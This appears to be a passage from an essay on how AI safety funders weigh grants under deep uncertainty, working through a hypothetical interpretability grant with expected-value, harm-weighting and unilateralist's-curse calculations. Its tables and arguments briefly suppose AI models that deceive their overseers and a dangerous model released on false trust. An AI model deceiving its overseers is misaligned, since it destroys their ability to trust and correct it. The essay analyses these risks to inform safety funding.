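Clifton changed jobs partly because he found such arguments convincing. He stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, he wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that people are clueless about whether trying to reduce s-risks would reduce or increase expected suffering. He thought the same might be true of trying to improve total welfare.

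The centre's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, but its board and the rest of its staff had not. Clifton didn't think he should lead an organisation whose priorities he no longer shared. He stayed on part-time, mainly to help with the transition, and began working part-time on grants at Polaris Ventures, where he would lead its animal welfare work. He thought cluelessness might also undermine the case for that work.

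*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* suggests that Clifton's reasons were similar to Karnofsky's. But Karnofsky gives odds slightly above one half and continues to work on AI, while Clifton thought he had no grounds for an overall judgement either way.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose setting aside, or "bracketing", the consequences we are clueless about and deciding on the basis of the rest. We may have no idea how bednets will affect the distant future, but we know they help children who would otherwise catch malaria. Kollin and colleagues argue that this approach favours helping people in the near term.

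Bracketing can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Its results also depend on which effects a person groups together. A funder could bracket almost everything that makes an interpretability project important, and so judge a project intended to prevent catastrophe only by whether it makes chatbots slightly better for current users. DiGiovanni, who helped develop the theory, doubts that its most convincing versions will guide decisions in practice.

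### Trying compared with not trying

In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, MichaelStJules (2021) raised the possibility that partly successful alignment research could increase suffering. An AI with a random goal would probably have no interest in creating conscious beings, while an AI whose goal was close to human values, but slightly wrong, might create vast numbers of them and treat them badly. Steven Byrnes gave a more practical answer later that year.

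Byrnes asked readers to imagine two equally skilled teams, each with an hour to prepare for a complicated new board game. One team studies the rules and plans for different situations. The other throws the rulebook away and watches television. The first team has no feedback yet, and its plans could be counterproductive, but Byrnes would still bet on that team. Similarly, he thinks a lot of safety research is better in expectation than ignoring the problem and improvising later.

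MichaelStJules accepted that private research was mostly harmless, but said this didn't make it good in expectation. Learning about some of these dangers had made him more clueless about almost every possible project.

The analogy supports thinking more than it supports publishing. A team that studies the rules in private doesn't help its opponents, but an alignment researcher who publishes a method may help companies build stronger models. The team also has a rulebook and knows what counts as winning, and DiGiovanni would say that people trying to improve the distant future have neither. But Byrnes is right that doing nothing is also a choice with unknown consequences, so uncertainty alone can't justify it.

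The two also disagreed about how common the difficult cases are. Byrnes thought most technical safety research had clear benefits and no comparably clear danger, while MichaelStJules thought almost none of it did. Byrnes, who disclosed a conflict of interest, compared excessive doubt to a firefighter refusing to spray a burning wall because nobody knows what will happen if it gets wet. He argued that a funder should worry about a specific way a project might backfire, but not about the mere fact that anything could happen.

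### Maximising expected value

Consider an invented two-year grant for an interpretability tool that finds the parts of a network responsible for a particular skill or habit. The alternative is a safe project worth 1 unit. A funder makes these estimates for the tool:

| Outcome | Probability | Effect | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comes of it | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Researchers use it to catch deceptive models | 20% | +40 | +8 |
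| Companies use it to build stronger models sooner | 9% | −30 | −2.7 |
| A company trusts it and releases a dangerous model | 1% | −300 | −3 |

The total is +2.3, so a funder who maximises expected value makes the grant. This rule counts every outcome the funder has thought of and gives none special treatment. But the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate well. If the chance of the worst outcome is 2% instead of 1%, and the chance that nothing happens is 69%, the total falls to −0.7. If the chance of the worst outcome is 0.5%, the total rises to +3.8. A funder who finds the whole range from 0.5% to 2% defensible can't say whether the grant is better than the safe project, or even whether it does good on average.

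A funder who compares many proposals also tends to pick those whose dangers it has overlooked, which is another form of the optimizer's curse. The funder could lower all its estimates to allow for this, but would have to guess by how much.

### Giving harm extra weight

Roman Leventov's *Assessment of AI safety agendas* treats possible harm as a separate factor. He cites the writer Nassim Taleb, who advises people to make many bets but limit how much ruin each one could cause. Interpretability is among the lines of research that worry Leventov. He gives no formula, but one simple version would count each unit of expected harm twice. With 8 units of expected good and 5.7 of expected harm, the grant would score 8 − (2 × 5.7) = −3.4, and the funder would reject it. The score is negative whenever harm is weighted by more than about 1.4.

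The choice of weight can therefore matter more than any fact about the project. A reader of Leventov's post gave an example using a calculator from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Its placeholder figures for a large project to reduce AI risk include a 97.3% chance of no effect. If the project has an effect, it has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing harm, with the harm 30% as large as the benefit. The expected harm cancels only about 13% of the expected good, but the reader reported that almost all of the calculator's methods of accounting for risk aversion gave the project a negative value.

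Some extra caution makes sense if funders usually underestimate harm. But this rule penalises possible harm from a grant and not from a refusal. If the tool would have caught a deceptive model, refusing the grant could also end in ruin. Taleb's advice suits a gambler who can stop playing, but a funder who rejects every risky project is still exposed to the risk from companies building powerful AI.

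### Refusing only very large or permanent harms

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* recommends ruling out, where possible, any option that might have a very large negative effect, and avoiding actions that are hard to reverse. It describes global health as relatively safe and expresses more concern about new fields where success is hard to measure, experts disagree, or spreading information could be dangerous. AI policy may be the riskiest field that 80,000 Hours recommends.

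A funder who follows this rule rejects the interpretability grant because of the 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model. But the 9% chance that companies use the tool to build stronger models carries nearly as much expected harm, 2.7 units compared with 3. If the funder found a way to remove the worst outcome, the grant might pass the screen without the funder ever considering this smaller harm.

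The funder also needs to decide how small a risk it can ignore. If it rejects only projects with at least a 1% chance of disaster, it could fund ten projects with a 0.5% chance each, which together have about a 5% chance of causing at least one disaster if the risks are independent. If it refuses to accept any risk, it may have to stop funding work on extreme risks. 80,000 Hours recognises that people can't always rule out risky options, and advises them to seek other perspectives, build expertise and avoid growing too quickly.

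### Changing the project

Byrnes suggested looking for changes to a publication that remove the danger and keep the benefit. This can be better than accepting or rejecting the whole project. For example, the researchers could publish what they learn about deception but share the tool with only a few trusted teams. The funder could also pay an independent group to test the tool before anyone relies on it.

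Suppose these changes reduce the benefit of catching deceptive models from 40 units to 35, because fewer people can use the tool. Suppose they also reduce the chance that companies use it to build stronger models from 9% to 3%, and the chance of the worst outcome from 1% to 0.5%. The expected value is then 7 − 0.9 − 1.5 = +4.6, twice the original figure.

This works only if the funder can identify the dangerous part and separate it from the useful part. This tool's ability to locate a skill might make it useful for both purposes. Anthropic's research on induction heads had no obvious dangerous section to remove, but it helped the designers of H3. MIRI's experience shows that restricting access can deprive researchers of the criticism they need. The changes also add new uncertainties, so they don't answer DiGiovanni's argument, but they are worth trying whenever a funder can name a specific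 danger.

### Deferring to other people

A funder might also ask what other funders think. This matters most when any one of them could go ahead alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this situation in their paper on the unilateralist's curse. 80,000 Hours repeats Bostrom's example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep the discovery secret, but one mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

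Suppose ten foundations consider the interpretability grant, and its true expected value is −10 because the table's estimates were wrong. Each foundation makes an independent estimate that is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of 10. Any one of them has only a 16% chance of thinking the grant is good. But a single foundation can fund the grant, and the chance that at least one of the ten thinks it is good is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. If they funded the grant only when a majority approved, the chance of funding it would fall to about 0.2%.

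Giving each foundation a veto would be a poor remedy, because it would block most good projects of this kind. If the grant's true expected value were +10, the same calculation gives an 82% chance that at least one foundation would wrongly consider it harmful. Bostrom and his co-authors favour a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to what others in the same position have decided or would decide.

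Deference can also fail when everyone makes the same mistake. Ten foundations that rely on the same adviser don't provide ten independent opinions, and if each assumes that somebody else has checked for harm, perhaps nobody has. 80,000 Hours recounts how Ignaz Semmelweis showed in 1847 that handwashing saved patients' lives, but fell out with his colleagues, who abandoned the practice. It presents this as a lesson about poor communication and bad relationships, but the story also shows that the majority can be wrong and that deferring to it can be disastrous.

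### Choosing on behalf of many people

In *What just happened?*, Ngo advises people to choose as though they were also deciding for many others, because others may copy them or reach the same decision by similar reasoning. Someone who is right about AI when most people are wrong may also have more influence than they expect, and Ngo thinks underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it. He adds that each choice helps set the field's norms, and that many people already feel they should act only in ways that everyone could.

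This could reverse the decision on the interpretability grant. Suppose ten funders are each considering a similar tool, and a single tool has 8 units of expected good and 5.7 of expected harm. The tools overlap, so ten of them might do only four times as much good as one, but they would do ten times as much harm because each gives companies something new to exploit. The expected total would then be 32 units of good and 57 of harm. Each funder would make the grant if it considered only its own project, but it would be better if they all refused.

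Ngo expects people who follow this advice to be less willing to join an unethical organisation in the hope of making it slightly better, or to race because they think they are "the good guys". He also expects them to prefer research that rewards deep investigation. The advice would also have ruled out the excuse that someone else would build chatbots anyway.

However, the best number of tools may be one or two, rather than ten or none. A rule that gives every funder the same answer can't divide up the work, so the funders would have to talk to each other or find another way to choose who goes ahead. The answer also depends on whom a funder includes in the group. Ten funders of interpretability might decide to refuse, but if the group includes everyone working on AI safety, the funder has to ask a much vaguer question about what kind of research they should all support. Ngo admits the principle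 is blunt, especially for people in unusual situations. He recommends applying it too often rather than too rarely, even if this means missing some opportunities, because applying it also makes people more trustworthy.

For more complicated decisions, he wants people to state publicly which beliefs their choice depends on, and to admit it if those beliefs prove false. The funder could announce that it expects safety researchers to catch a deceptive model with the tool before any company uses the tool to make training cheaper. If a company used it first, the announcement would not undo the harm, but others would have good reason to doubt the funder's next prediction.
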